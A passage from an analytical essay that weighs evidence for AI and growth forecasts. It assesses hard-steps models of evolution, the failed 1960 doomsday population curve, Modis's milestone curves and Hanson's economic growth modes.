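If a step took a billion years, they could confidently reject an average of 100 million years, because the step should have happened sooner. But they couldn't reject an average of a trillion years, or a trillion trillion, because beyond a certain point, a longer average explains the dates almost equally well.

In one version with three steps (life, eukaryotes and intelligence), the prior probability was 27% that waiting times were short enough to give a planet like ours more than a 1% chance of reaching intelligence. Taking the dates into account reduced that probability to about 0.2%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that intelligent life is probably extremely rare.

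Much of this result comes from the prior, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge. The dates are evidence against fast steps but can't distinguish slow steps from extremely slow ones, so the result depends heavily on the prior's upper limit of 10^10 billion years. If the limit were about 40 billion years, the three-step model would give a 10% probability that intelligence arises on more than a tenth of such planets. They consider a limit that low unrealistic, but nobody knows the chemistry of these steps well enough to set one with confidence.

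The conclusion also depends on treating our existence as uninformative. Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like themselves exist. Suppose a coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Someone who follows the rule and knows only that they are one of those people considers tails 100 times as likely as heads. Applied to evolution, the rule strongly favours hypotheses on which planets produce intelligence easily. It also makes people who accept it nearly certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe is enormous or infinite, and many philosophers see this as a reason to reject it. Shulman and Bostrom consider the choice between the rules unsettled.

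### Were the steps hard at all?

Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. People usually infer that a step was hard if it seems to have happened only once, but other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace. Around 100 million years ago, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures, more than 900 million years after the ancestors of plants and algae did. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out in the Precambrian, nobody today would know that this step had happened twice.

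The first origin of life may also have prevented a second. Early cells could have outcompeted any newer form of life, and the oxygen that photosynthesis released destroyed the conditions in which life first arose.

They argue that we appeared late because the Earth became habitable for us late. Complex cells and animals need oxygen, which became a lasting part of the atmosphere only about 2.2 billion years ago, after 52% of the Earth's history had passed. Humans need at least half of today's level, which the atmosphere reached permanently about 400 million years ago, after 91% had passed. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter. They propose testing the two models by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of distant planets. If the steps were easy, oxygen should be common on older Earth-like planets.

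Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which the last two of their steps were impossible until oxygen levels rose and vertebrates reached land. This made fast rates more plausible, but over 60% of the probability stayed on rates that would produce intelligence on fewer than one planet in a trillion. Carter had argued in 2007 that a hard step might itself have caused the rise of oxygen. Sexual reproduction could have led to new organisms whose buried remains took carbon out of circulation and left more oxygen in the air.

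In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a reply to Mills and colleagues, Hanson concedes that any single step might have waited for the right conditions. But he finds it hard to explain without hard steps why the gaps are similar to one another and to the billion years the Earth has left. The similarity among the gaps is weak evidence, given how people choose the candidate steps. Their similarity to the Earth's remaining time is Carter's original coincidence. Mills and colleagues can answer that oxygen depended on slow geological processes, such as the cooling of the Earth's mantle, which also take billions of years, but they still need such processes to finish in time on most planets like ours. The dispute remains open, and better measurements of ancient oxygen may do more to settle it than further statistics.

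### What this means for AI forecasts

The dispute matters for AI because of an old argument that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do it too. The most literal way would be to rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of the world's nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 reached 10^16. Engineers could reduce the computation needed by an unknown but probably large amount by searching more cleverly.

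If Carter is right, even the higher figure could be much too low, because it covers only a planet where evolution produced intelligence. If one life-bearing planet in a million does so, a blind search would on average need about a million times as much computation. Engineers may be able to skip the unlikely steps, particularly if these came before nervous systems. The evidence from octopuses and crows makes that more plausible, as does the limit of at most about one hard step since our lineage split from the chimpanzees'. But a single step can be arbitrarily hard, so this limit doesn't show that the last stretch to human intelligence was easy.

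If Mills and colleagues are right, our history is closer to typical and the argument that intelligence is feasible is stronger. But the dates would be less useful for predicting the speed of AI, because they mostly reflect how long the planet took to accumulate oxygen, which AI developers don't have to wait for.

The even spacing of hard steps also doesn't imply that the next transition is 0.9 billion years away. Selection guarantees only the steps that observers needed in order to exist, and AI takeoff isn't one of them. If takeoff were as hard as Carter's steps, the expected wait would be its full average time, unshortened by selection, which is longer than the Earth will stay habitable. Hanson expects that if our descendants ever spread visibly through space, they will do so in far less than a million years. He infers that only short delays and one-off chances lie ahead, with no more hard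 steps. That inference depends on a judgement about how fast technology can now move, which doesn't come from the dates of the earlier steps.

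## How have predictions drawn from accelerating sequences turned out?

Several people have extended an accelerating sequence to a particular date, and some of those dates have passed. The most famous was Friday, 13 November 2026, when world population would have become infinite if it had kept to a curve that three scientists fitted in 1960. The actual population that autumn was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

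### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published the curve in the journal *Science*. As Shendruk (2026) recounts in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, they fitted it to 24 estimates of past population. The result was

*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that population roughly doubles whenever the time left halves. The doubling time is therefore about half the time left, which was 33 years in 1960, five and a half years in 2016 and five months at the end of 2025.

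The three had a reason to expect this shape. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) explains that a population of bacteria with unlimited food grows exponentially, but people can also think. If a larger population invents more, and the inventions keep more people alive, the percentage growth rate can rise with the population. When it rises in direct proportion to the population, the curve is a hyperbola.

The paper set doomsday on von Foerster's 115th birthday, 13 November 2026, as a joke. It gives the date an error of plus or minus five and a half years, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

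The table compares the curve with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population on the 1960 curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| End of 2025 | 205 | 8.3 |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, but the growth rate had departed from the curve well before that. On the curve, annual growth rises from 1.5% in 1960 to 1.9% in 1975 and 2.7% in 1990. The real rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.8% by 1990. Population stayed close to the curve for so long partly because it had been above it, by 13% in 1975, and the curve didn't reach it until the early 1990s. Someone who checked only the population total in 1990 would have thought the forecast was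 doing well, even though growth had begun to slow more than twenty years earlier.

The forecast fails even at the late end of its error margin. If we move the singularity to 2032 and leave the rest of the formula unchanged, it still predicts a population of about 33 billion in December 2026. The margin covers the uncertainty in estimating the curve's end date from the data, but not the chance that population stops following the curve.

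### Why population left the curve

Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, told the Austrian press agency that the model fits the data from 1600 to about 1950 extraordinarily well (News.at, *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026*, 2026). He attributes the faster growth of recent centuries mainly to falling death rates, especially among children. Once most children survive, further progress can't speed up growth much. Biology would have stopped the acceleration in any case. By 2016, matching the curve would have required growth of about 9% a year. Even if nobody had died, that would have taken 90 births per 1,000 people, far more than any country has recorded.

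Population growth slowed long before the population reached that limit, because people chose to have fewer children. Women now have slightly less than half as many children on average as in 1960, according to MacEachern, cited in *Alle skulle dø i november 2026* (Pedersen, 2026). The United Nations expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the forecast in *Science* in October 2026. According to News.at, he considers the mathematics sound and credits von Foerster with recognising faster-than-exponential growth. He argues that the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic change as a universal law. He also warns against extrapolating today's falling birth rates indefinitely.

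Luis Rocha, a complexity scientist who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks Birchenall missed the irony. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026), he writes that von Foerster wanted to show how badly extrapolation works in systems that regulate themselves. The 1960 paper does call for a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, and von Foerster suggested heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Rocha is probably right about the intention, but this matters more for von Foerster's reputation than for the evidence. The curve had a plausible mechanism and had fitted more than three centuries of data, yet it did not predict the slowdown.

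This failure is strong evidence against predicting a date by extrapolating a hyperbola, but growth did accelerate before 1960. The mechanism failed because extra wealth and knowledge stopped producing extra people. A process that doesn't depend on births might not fail in that way, although it could fail in another.

### How Modis turns gaps into complexity

Modis expects technological change to slow down, just as population growth did. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he argues that society restrains runaway trends, citing overpopulation, AIDS and deadly car accidents as examples. He also uses his list of milestones to make dated forecasts, both for a slowdown and for continued acceleration.

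To make them, he first converts the gaps between milestones into amounts of "complexity". He assumes that the importance of a milestone is the complexity it adds multiplied by the length of the quiet period that follows:

importance = Δ*C* × Δ*T*

He then assumes that all 28 milestones are equally important. The added complexity Δ*C* is therefore proportional to 1/Δ*T*. The milestone around 1950 gets a value of 1/45, or 0.022, because 45 years passed before the internet. The Big Bang gets about 0.0000000002, because the next milestone came 5.5 billion years later. The internet cannot be given a value until the next milestone arrives.

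This procedure calculates complexity by taking the reciprocal of the time between milestones. It doesn't measure complexity in any ordinary sense, and every doubt about the dates applies equally to the complexity values. The assumption that milestones are equally important also has odd results. If two milestones came 18 months apart, the first would automatically have added 30 times as much complexity as the one around 1950.

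Modis fits two curves to these values, using the number of the milestone (first, second, third) in place of the calendar year. On the exponential curve, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before. On the other, the running total follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve:

*X* = *M* / (1 + e^(−α(*n* − *n*₀)))

Here *n* is the milestone number, *M* the ceiling, *n*₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. The total grows almost exponentially at first, grows fastest at the midpoint, and then slows as it approaches the ceiling. The complexity each milestone adds therefore follows a bell-shaped curve.

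An exponential and an S-curve are hard to tell apart early on because the first part of an S-curve is nearly exponential. If the S-curve has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by *p*/(1 − *p*). The difference is 1% when the S-curve is at 1% of its ceiling, 15% at 13%, and 100% at 50%. Modis suggests that people would agree the curves differ once the difference reaches 15%. He says the trend in the milestone data departs from the exponential only after milestone 23, which includes the fall of Rome. The earlier milestones, which cover most of the history of the universe, therefore can't help anyone choose between predictions of a runaway and a slowdown.

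Modis reports that both curves fit about equally well except at the last value, where the exponential is too high. His forecasts imply that the exponential puts the gap after the 1950 milestone at about 29 years, compared with 45 in his data. The case for a slowdown therefore rests largely on one gap. Choosing the personal computer, around 1980, as the milestone after the transistor would have given almost exactly the exponential value.

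### Three forecasts from one list

The table shows when the next five milestones after the internet would fall on Modis's two curves and on the hyperbola that Korotayev fitted to the same list. On the hyperbola, the gap to the next milestone is the time left until 2029 divided by 2.054.

| Curve | Dates of the next five milestones |
|---|---|
| Modis's exponential | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
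| Korotayev's hyperbola | 2012, 2020, 2024, 2027, 2028 |
| Modis's logistic | 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270, 2515 |

The first two rows look alike because Modis's trend is exponential when measured per milestone but hyperbolic when measured in calendar years. The gaps between milestones, roughly 14, 6.5, 3.1 and 1.5 years, keep shrinking by the same factor, so they add up to a finite total. Infinitely many further milestones would have followed within about eight months of the fifth. His 2012 chapter has a different timetable, in which the exponential trend brings more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. On the later table, the series would have ended by then.

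Modis also has a theoretical reason to prefer the logistic curve. When cream is stirred into coffee, the liquid is simple to describe at first, complicated while the two swirl together, and simple again once they have mixed. He expects the complexity of our world to rise and fall in the same way, and thinks it is now near its peak. But the coffee is a closed system, and Modis acknowledges that the world of his milestones is open. The Earth will keep receiving energy from the Sun for billions of years. Even if complexity must eventually fall, we can't tell from the analogy whether it will peak this century or a million years from now.

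S-curves can also produce bad forecasts. In his 2012 chapter, Modis wrote that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and wouldn't rise much above 67% in the European Union. He expected it to climb elsewhere from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, though he thought it could grow further later as poorer countries built the infrastructure. By 2024, more than 90% of people were online in both the United States and the European Union, and roughly two thirds were online elsewhere. Modis had treated a temporary slowdown as the end of growth, much as von Foerster's curve had extended an acceleration that was about to end.

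### Did the five milestones arrive?

About twenty years after drawing up his list, Modis concluded that none of the five milestones on the exponential curve had arrived. He wrote that there had been many smaller advances, but nothing like the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He took this as support for the logistic curve.

He is right about the most demanding reading of the forecast. If five changes on the scale of the industrial revolution had happened between 2009 and 2021, they would be obvious. But the last few items on his own list are smaller than that, and whether the forecast failed by their standard depends on who is judging. A defender of the exponential could propose the smartphone for 2009, CRISPR gene editing for 2015, the transformer (the design behind modern language models) for 2018, mRNA vaccines for 2020 and AI that predicts the shapes of proteins for 2021. Some of these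 dates are off by two or three years, but so are plenty of dates in the original list. I strongly doubt that all five belong beside the invention of agriculture, but I have the same doubt about sequencing the human genome, which is on the original list.

As of December 2026, modern AI is the obvious candidate for the next milestone, but the result depends heavily on how milestones are counted. If modern AI is one milestone, dated to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it came about 27 years after the internet. That gap is shorter than the previous one of 45 years, so the acceleration has continued, but it is almost midway between the 14 years on the exponential curve and the 38 on the logistic. Someone else might count image recognition in 2012, chatbots in 2022 and AI agents a few years later as three milestones, which looks much more like runaway acceleration.

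Modis has suggested a way to count progress in AI as evidence of a slowdown. He proposes that achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars, could together form the single milestone of 2033. He compares this with his milestone for 1900, which combines electricity, radio, the car and the aeroplane. The date is flexible too, because he dates a cluster by averaging the dates of its events. A cluster of events spread evenly from 2012 to 2054 would be dated 2033.

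Another difficulty is that Modis's definition of importance includes the length of the quiet period after a milestone, which nobody knows until the next milestone has come. So when he gave his verdict, nobody could yet have applied the definition to the most recent events. Recognizing a milestone can also take decades. Engineers connected the first computers of the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, in 1969, but Modis dates the internet to 1995.

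A forecast that nobody can score is weak evidence for either side, because the verdict depends more on the judge than on what happened. Suppose, for illustration, that a sceptic has a 90% chance of finding no new milestones if change is slowing, and an 80% chance if it is still accelerating. The sceptic's verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, which moves an undecided reader from 50% to 53% in favour of a slowdown. An enthusiast who finds five milestones provides equally little evidence of acceleration. Von Foerster's forecast was much more useful in this respect, because both sides could count people and agree on the answer.

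### The dates still to come

The next dates are close. Korotayev's curves end in 2027 for Panov's list and in 2029 for the list by Modis that Kurzweil used. They fall near the present largely because of how people compile such lists, and earlier dates from the same lists, such as Panov's own 2004, have passed without settling anything. (David Roodman's date of 2047 comes from economic output and needs a separate assessment.)

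One dramatic event would not be enough to confirm the curves. The curve for the Modis list puts milestones about a year apart at the end of 2026, six months apart at the start of 2028 and three months apart by the middle of that year. If it is right, 2028 should bring several separate changes, each comparable to the internet or the transistor. Such a series would be striking evidence that the pace had kept rising.

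A single breakthrough in AI, however large, wouldn't confirm predictions drawn from accelerating sequences, since many other views of AI also allow for one. The arrival of human-level AI in 2029 wouldn't confirm them either. Korotayev notes that Kurzweil himself has more recently given that year, and Kurzweil bases his forecasts on trends in computing, so a correct forecast would be evidence for those trends.

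An uneventful 2029 would count against anyone who expects the hyperbola to continue to the end. But Korotayev and Modis expect the acceleration to give way to a slowdown at about this time, so they could count the same uneventful year as a success. The dates would be a real test only if the people who use them said now which outcome they expect, and let judges who haven't seen the curves decide what counts as a milestone.

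## What do brain growth and cosmic expansion add to economic growth modes?

Hanson's growth modes are based on a quantity that one can at least try to measure, which the milestone lists lack. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes two million years of human history as three long periods of steady growth with two switches between them. Two switches are a very small sample. A 2000 revision of the paper enlarges the sample by counting the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, and in 2008 Hanson suggested the growth of the universe as a still earlier one.

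### Three modes in one formula

Hanson measures world product by the number of people it could support at subsistence level. For most of history this number was close to the actual population, because extra output mostly fed extra people. He took most of his figures from the economic historian DeLong (1998), who derived early output from population estimates. DeLong also multiplied output per head since 1800 by an additional factor of four, "somewhat arbitrarily", because most of what people now buy did not exist then. Before 10,000 BC, Hanson instead used two newer estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC.

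He first tried adding up exponential curves. The best fit needed four of them, including one with a doubling time of 58 years that corresponded to no obvious period of history and seemed to be there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. So he replaced the sum with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace one another:

*C* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

Here *x* is the output of the old mode, *y* that of the new one, and *a* the substitution parameter. If *a* is 1, the formula is a plain sum. If *a* is large, the total nearly equals the larger output, so growth switches sharply when the new mode overtakes the old. As *a* approaches zero, the two modes complement each other more and the switch becomes very slow. Hanson combined hunting with farming this way, then combined the result with industry. This version has as many free parameters as the four-term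 sum and fits slightly better.

| Mode | Doubling time | Year it began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brain | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 | over 9.2 by 2000 |

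The speed-up is the doubling time of one mode divided by that of the next. The fit covers only the three human modes, so the brain row is not one of its results.

Smooth hyperbolic curves can describe the same history without any modes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits one such curve and calls Hanson's model "sui generis". He points out that Hanson's formula has the growth behind every later revolution already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, at levels too low to notice. This cannot be literally true, because an industrial sector that doubles every 6.3 years would have been smaller in 4856 BC than in 2020 by a factor of about 10^328, much less than one atom's worth of industry. The formula is best read as a description of when growth rates changed.

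Hanson explains the changes between growth modes by suggesting that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. On this view, most inventions help to sustain an existing mode. In a blog post, *The Growth Groove Game*, he lists two dozen candidates for inventions that helped to start a new one, from language to patents, and admits that nobody knows which ones mattered.

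### How abrupt were the switches?

The substitution parameter is 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson interprets the first figure as a sign that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming released workers for factories and factories supplied better tools.

One can turn these parameters into dates. The growth rate of the whole economy is a weighted average of the rates of the two modes, and the weight on the new mode is

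*s* = *y*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)

When the new mode is much faster than the old, *s* rises from 10% to 90% in about 6.34/*a* of the new mode's doubling times. For farming, that is 2.6 doubling times, or 2,400 years. For industry, it is 67 doubling times, or about 425 years, from roughly 1810 to 2230. The industrial switch therefore takes fewer years than the farming one, but it is much more gradual relative to the growth rate it leads to.

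On this reading, the industrial revolution is only half complete, and growth should still be rising towards 11% or 12% a year. The formula gives a growth rate of about 5.7% in 2020, but world output has been growing by about 3% a year. DeLong's allowance for new goods averages about 0.7% a year, which closes only part of the gap. The world economy has therefore never grown as fast as the 6.3-year doubling time implies, and every forecast below that starts from it has the same problem.

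The same arithmetic shows how much the parameter matters for an AI takeoff. Suppose the next mode doubles every 2.3 weeks. If it complements the industrial economy as closely as industry complemented farming, the growth rate would take about three years to go from 10% to 90% of the way to its new level. If it replaced the old economy as farming replaced hunting, the same change would take six weeks. Hanson's data contain only one example of each, so forecasters can't use them to determine which to expect.

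Hanson later dropped this contrast in *Testing My Growth Model*, another post on his blog, where he assumes that the two switches were about equally smooth and infers that growth sped up gradually between 100,000 and 5,000 years ago. He supports this with archaeological finds, such as a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of artefacts typical of much later sites. If he is right, the sharp switch in the earlier fit probably comes from missing data. He calls the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

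### The largest brain as a growth mode

To extend the series backwards, Hanson used two estimates by the palaeontologist Dale Russell. Since the Cambrian explosion, the mass of the largest animal has doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size about every 50 million. The second measure divides brain volume by body volume to the power of two thirds, so the growth rates combine as

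1/50 + (2/3)/70 ≈ 1/34

The size of the largest brain doubled about every 34 million years, or 16 times in 550 million years. Hanson includes brain growth because he reasons that an economy could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. He therefore treats brain growth as the relevant process before the human population began to spread.

Hanson writes in the paper that brain size "isn't directly comparable" because it isn't obviously a growth in world product. He omits this caveat in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson 2007), where he lists animals with larger brains as the first of "four key growth modes". He also writes there that each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the last, although the doubling times he gives for farming and industry, 1,000 years and 15 years, differ by a factor of only 67.

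### How fast would the next mode be?

If the next speed-up equals one of the three in the table, the economy's doubling time would fall from the industrial 6.3 years to 2.1 weeks (using the brain factor), 1.3 weeks (hunting to farming) or 2.3 weeks (farming to industry). Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The brain factor lies between the other two, so the range is 1.3 to 2.3 weeks with or without it. Hanson's forecast of speed therefore doesn't depend on the comparison between brains and economies.

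The choice of formula affects the estimate much more. The four-term sum, fitted to the same data, gives next doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, because the extra 58-year mode adds two much smaller speed-ups to the sample. An economy that doubles every four years grows by 19% a year, which falls short of explosive growth. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which first announced the idea, gave a similar range of one month to four years. The later estimate is more precise because it drops a mode that was hard to interpret. Dropping it was reasonable but not necessary, since the two formulas fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%.

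The figures in Hanson's popular account aren't quite consistent either. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he says that the world economy doubles in about 15 years and that a new switch would speed it up by a factor of 60 to 250, so that it would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But 15 years divided by 250 is three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. A week to a month roughly follows from the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years, but the factor of 60 comes from dividing farming's 900 years by 15. Using 6.3 years in both calculations would raise the smallest factor to about 144 and give the original range of one to two weeks.

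The same thing happens in Hanson (2026), *Our Eight Great Contests*, which gives doubling times of 40 million years for the largest brains, 250,000 years for humans, 1,000 for farmers and 20 for industry. The successive speed-ups are factors of 160, 250 and 50, so the brain factor of 160 is again between the other two. Hanson expects a fifth era to double "in roughly a month", but only the factor of 250 gives a month, while the factor of 50 gives nearly five.

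An economy that doubles in five months would still be astonishing, so these slips don't change the basic forecast. But they suggest treating the speed as uncertain by at least a factor of ten. Hanson has generally presented the forecast cautiously. The abstract of a later version of the paper says that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days, and Hanson complained that the 2008 article opened "a bit too boldly". His last draft said that a new discontinuity may come, but the printed text says that he expects one.

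None of these figures involves AI. Hanson introduces it through a separate argument about what could speed up a whole economy. Farming, mining and transport each make up only a few per cent of output in rich countries, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them would have little effect on the total. Wages make up about two thirds of income, so machines that can replace human labour are the most plausible cause of an economy-wide speed-up.

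### When would it come?

Including brain growth as a mode greatly changes the estimated date of the next mode. Hanson estimates this date by asking when the industrial era will have lasted as long as an earlier era. He measures length in doublings instead of years, which fits his idea that a new mode needs an economy of a certain size.

| Version | Dates from human modes | Date from brain mode |
|---|---|---|
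| Four-term sum | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| Substitution formula, doublings of world product | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Substitution formula, doublings of the mode's own output | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |
| 2008 article | already overdue | about 2075 |

Three of the dates from human modes had passed before Hanson revised the paper in 2000. The 1963 date comes from the short 58-year mode in the four-term sum. The 1976 and 1996 dates had passed because, in the substitution formula, industry had already multiplied world product more than hunting or farming did. By that measure, the human modes indicate only that the next switch is late. The brain mode gives a date that still lies ahead because, unlike the hunting and farming modes, it lasted for far more doublings. Its 16 doublings multiplied brain size by 65,536, whereas hunting multiplied output by about 480 and farming by about 190.

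Even the date of about 2075 depends on the unobserved 6.3-year mode. In 2008, Hanson counted ten doublings of the industrial economy, leaving six to go. At 15 years each, the remaining six would last until 2098. They would end by 2075 only if growth kept accelerating towards the fitted rate. If the economy keeps growing at 3% a year, the sixteenth doubling will finish around 2150.

### What two or three cases can support

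Hanson's method assumes that past and future speed-ups are drawn from the same fixed distribution. If they are, one can say how far to trust the range without knowing the distribution's shape.

Put the next speed-up in order of size with the past ones. If the draws are interchangeable, the next one is equally likely to land in any position. Two past values leave three positions: below both, between them and above both. The chance that the next value falls between them is therefore 1/3. Three past values leave four positions, two of which lie inside the range, so the chance is 1/2. In general, for *n* past values,

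*P*(next value within the past range) = (*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1)

So the brain mode affects the speed forecast only by raising, from one in three to one in two, the chance that the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is right. The remaining probability is split equally between faster and slower growth, and the calculation doesn't show how far outside the range the answer might lie. It also assumes that there will be another switch, but industry may be the last mode, as Hanson accepts.

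The same reasoning applies to when the industrial era will end. Measured in doublings of world product, industry has already outlasted both hunting and farming, so those two eras set no upper limit on how much longer it will last. If brain growth counts as a third era, it weakly suggests that industry is about equally likely to end before or after its sixteenth doubling, again assuming that it ends at all.

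Yet the speed-ups can't be fully independent draws, because neighbouring factors share a doubling time. Hanson's doubling time for hunting appears in two of the three factors. It depends on the two early population estimates and the level that farming started from, and he says only that genetic evidence "cannot reject" steady growth in between. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the brain factor would fall from 152 to 76 and the farming factor would rise from 246 to 493. The forecast would widen to between 0.7 and 4.3 weeks, and the brain factor would then set the upper end.

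### Would the method have worked before?

Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. The four-term sum predicted that output would grow by a factor of 35, close to the actual 37. The substitution formula predicted a factor of only 22, mainly because it put the arrival of the industrial mode at 2060 instead of 2020. But its estimate of the new doubling time, 6.4 years, hardly differed from the later estimate. He concluded that the models predict growth rates more reliably than dates.

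But industry was well under way by 1900, so this test shows that the method can extend a switch that has begun. Forecasters today want to know about a future switch. Their closest parallel would be someone in 1700 who knew the figures for brains, hunting and farming.

That person would have expected farming's doubling time of 909 years to shrink by a factor of 246 or 152, to 3.7 or 6.0 years. The second figure, from the brain mode, is very close to the fitted 6.3. Both are far too fast for the actual economy since then, which has taken 15 years or more to double. The timing forecasts would have been badly wrong. Industry would have overtaken farming around AD 3200 if farming had added as many doublings as hunting, and around AD 9700 if it had added as many as the brain mode. One case can't establish how good the method is, but here including the brain mode improved the forecast of speed,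 at least against the fitted value, and made the forecast of timing several thousand years worse.

### Dividing brains by people

The factor of 152 divides the doubling time of brain size by the doubling time of the hunter population. It is a pure number, like the factors of 246 and 144, but those describe changes in the growth rate of a single quantity. The factor of 246, for example, means that human output began to grow 246 times as fast. No single quantity sped up 152 times when hunting began, because the factor compares the population's growth rate with the earlier growth rate of brains.

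The number also depends on how brain size is measured. Volume is proportional to the cube of length, so if brain volume doubles every 34 million years, brain length doubles every 102 million, and the factor becomes 455. The human factors don't have this weakness as long as the same measure is used throughout, because cubing world product would cut each doubling time to a third without changing the ratios between them.

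The date of 2075 depends on choosing absolute brain size, and Russell's two original measures would have been just as natural a choice. Relative brain size gives a speed-up of 223 and body mass gives 313, which would put the next doubling time at 1.5 or 1.1 weeks, so the forecast of speed barely changes. But relative brain size doubled only 11 times and body mass only 8. On Hanson's 2008 count of ten industrial doublings, the first would make the next switch due in the early 2020s and the second would make it overdue.

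Tracking the largest brain is hard to defend as a description of what led to humans. The largest brains today belong to sperm whales and weigh about 8 kilograms, roughly six times as much as ours. Our ancestors of two million years ago had brains of less than a kilogram. Hanson's condition that the animal must live on land and have hands explains why whales didn't found an economy, but it also means that the next growth mode didn't depend on the record for the largest brain. Even if it had, we couldn't infer from 16 doublings of brain size how many times an economy must double before it can support a faster mode.

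A defender could reply that the brain factor could have taken any value, yet it came out close to the others. This agreement is mildly surprising. If the doubling time could have been anything from a million to a billion years, with each order of magnitude equally plausible, the factor had about an 8% chance of falling between 144 and 246. But several measures of animal evolution were available, and two of the three above give factors within that range or very near its edge, so a match was easier to find than 8% suggests. Also, no one has a theory of why animal evolution and human economies would speed up by similar factors.

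One reader of Hanson's 2026 post asked whether it was strange that each era's doubling time refers to a different thing. When Hanson used the modes in his debate with Yudkowsky over how suddenly AI would arrive, a commenter on *The Weak Inside View* objected that anyone who looked closely could find many more than four such shifts, such as the evolution of multicellular life. Once a mode no longer has to be a stage in the growth of one quantity, little prevents someone compiling a list of modes from adding more, the same freedom that weakened the milestone lists.

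### The universe as a growth mode

The 2008 article suggests an even earlier era, "defined by the growth of the universe", that ran from shortly after the Big Bang to the first animals. Hanson calls identifying the two earliest eras and weighing their relevance "very speculative". He still counts "perhaps five eras" in which something doubled at fixed intervals, with doubling in each era 60 to 250 times faster than in the one before.

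For the universe to fit that range, it would have to double every 2 to 8.5 billion years. When the first animals appeared, it did. In the standard cosmological model, the volume of space was then doubling about every 3.3 billion years. (Its radius was doubling about every 10 billion, which would make the speed-up too large.)

But the doubling time wasn't fixed. When the universe was a billion years old, its volume took only about 0.4 billion years to double. The percentage rate of expansion has fallen ever since the opening period of Hanson's era, so the era doesn't meet his own definition of a growth mode. No later mode replaced expansion, either. Farming and hunting contributed to the same total, and farming grew until it dwarfed hunting. Space goes on expanding at much the same rate whatever animals do, and its volume can't be added to brain size to make a single total.

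Counting the universe's expansion as a growth mode would give a forecaster a fourth speed-up and, by the formula above, a 3/5 chance that the next speed-up falls within the range of past ones. The forecaster couldn't use it to date the next speed-up, because the number of doublings depends on when the era starts. The volume of space doubled about eight times between a billion years after the Big Bang and the first animals. If the era starts at 100 million years, which is equally "shortly after the big bang", it doubled about fifteen times.

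## Is the economic record better evidence than the milestone record?

Including brain sizes and the volume of space weakens Hanson's series, because the main advantage of economic history is that it follows one quantity throughout. Without them, a forecaster still has estimates of gross world product covering twelve thousand years.

A record is better evidence if it follows one quantity, but it also matters whether someone chose that quantity before seeing the pattern, how reliable the early figures are, and whether anyone has tested a mechanism for the pattern. The record's value also depends on how many independent transitions it contains and whether it can show a slowdown as well as an acceleration.

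The two records have a common origin. According to Roodman, François Meyer was perhaps the first person to describe a law of acceleration in human history, which he did in 1947. Meyer's human data were four milestones at which development sped up: 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years. Researchers turned to population figures in 1960, and in 1998 DeLong published the first estimates of output going back a million years.

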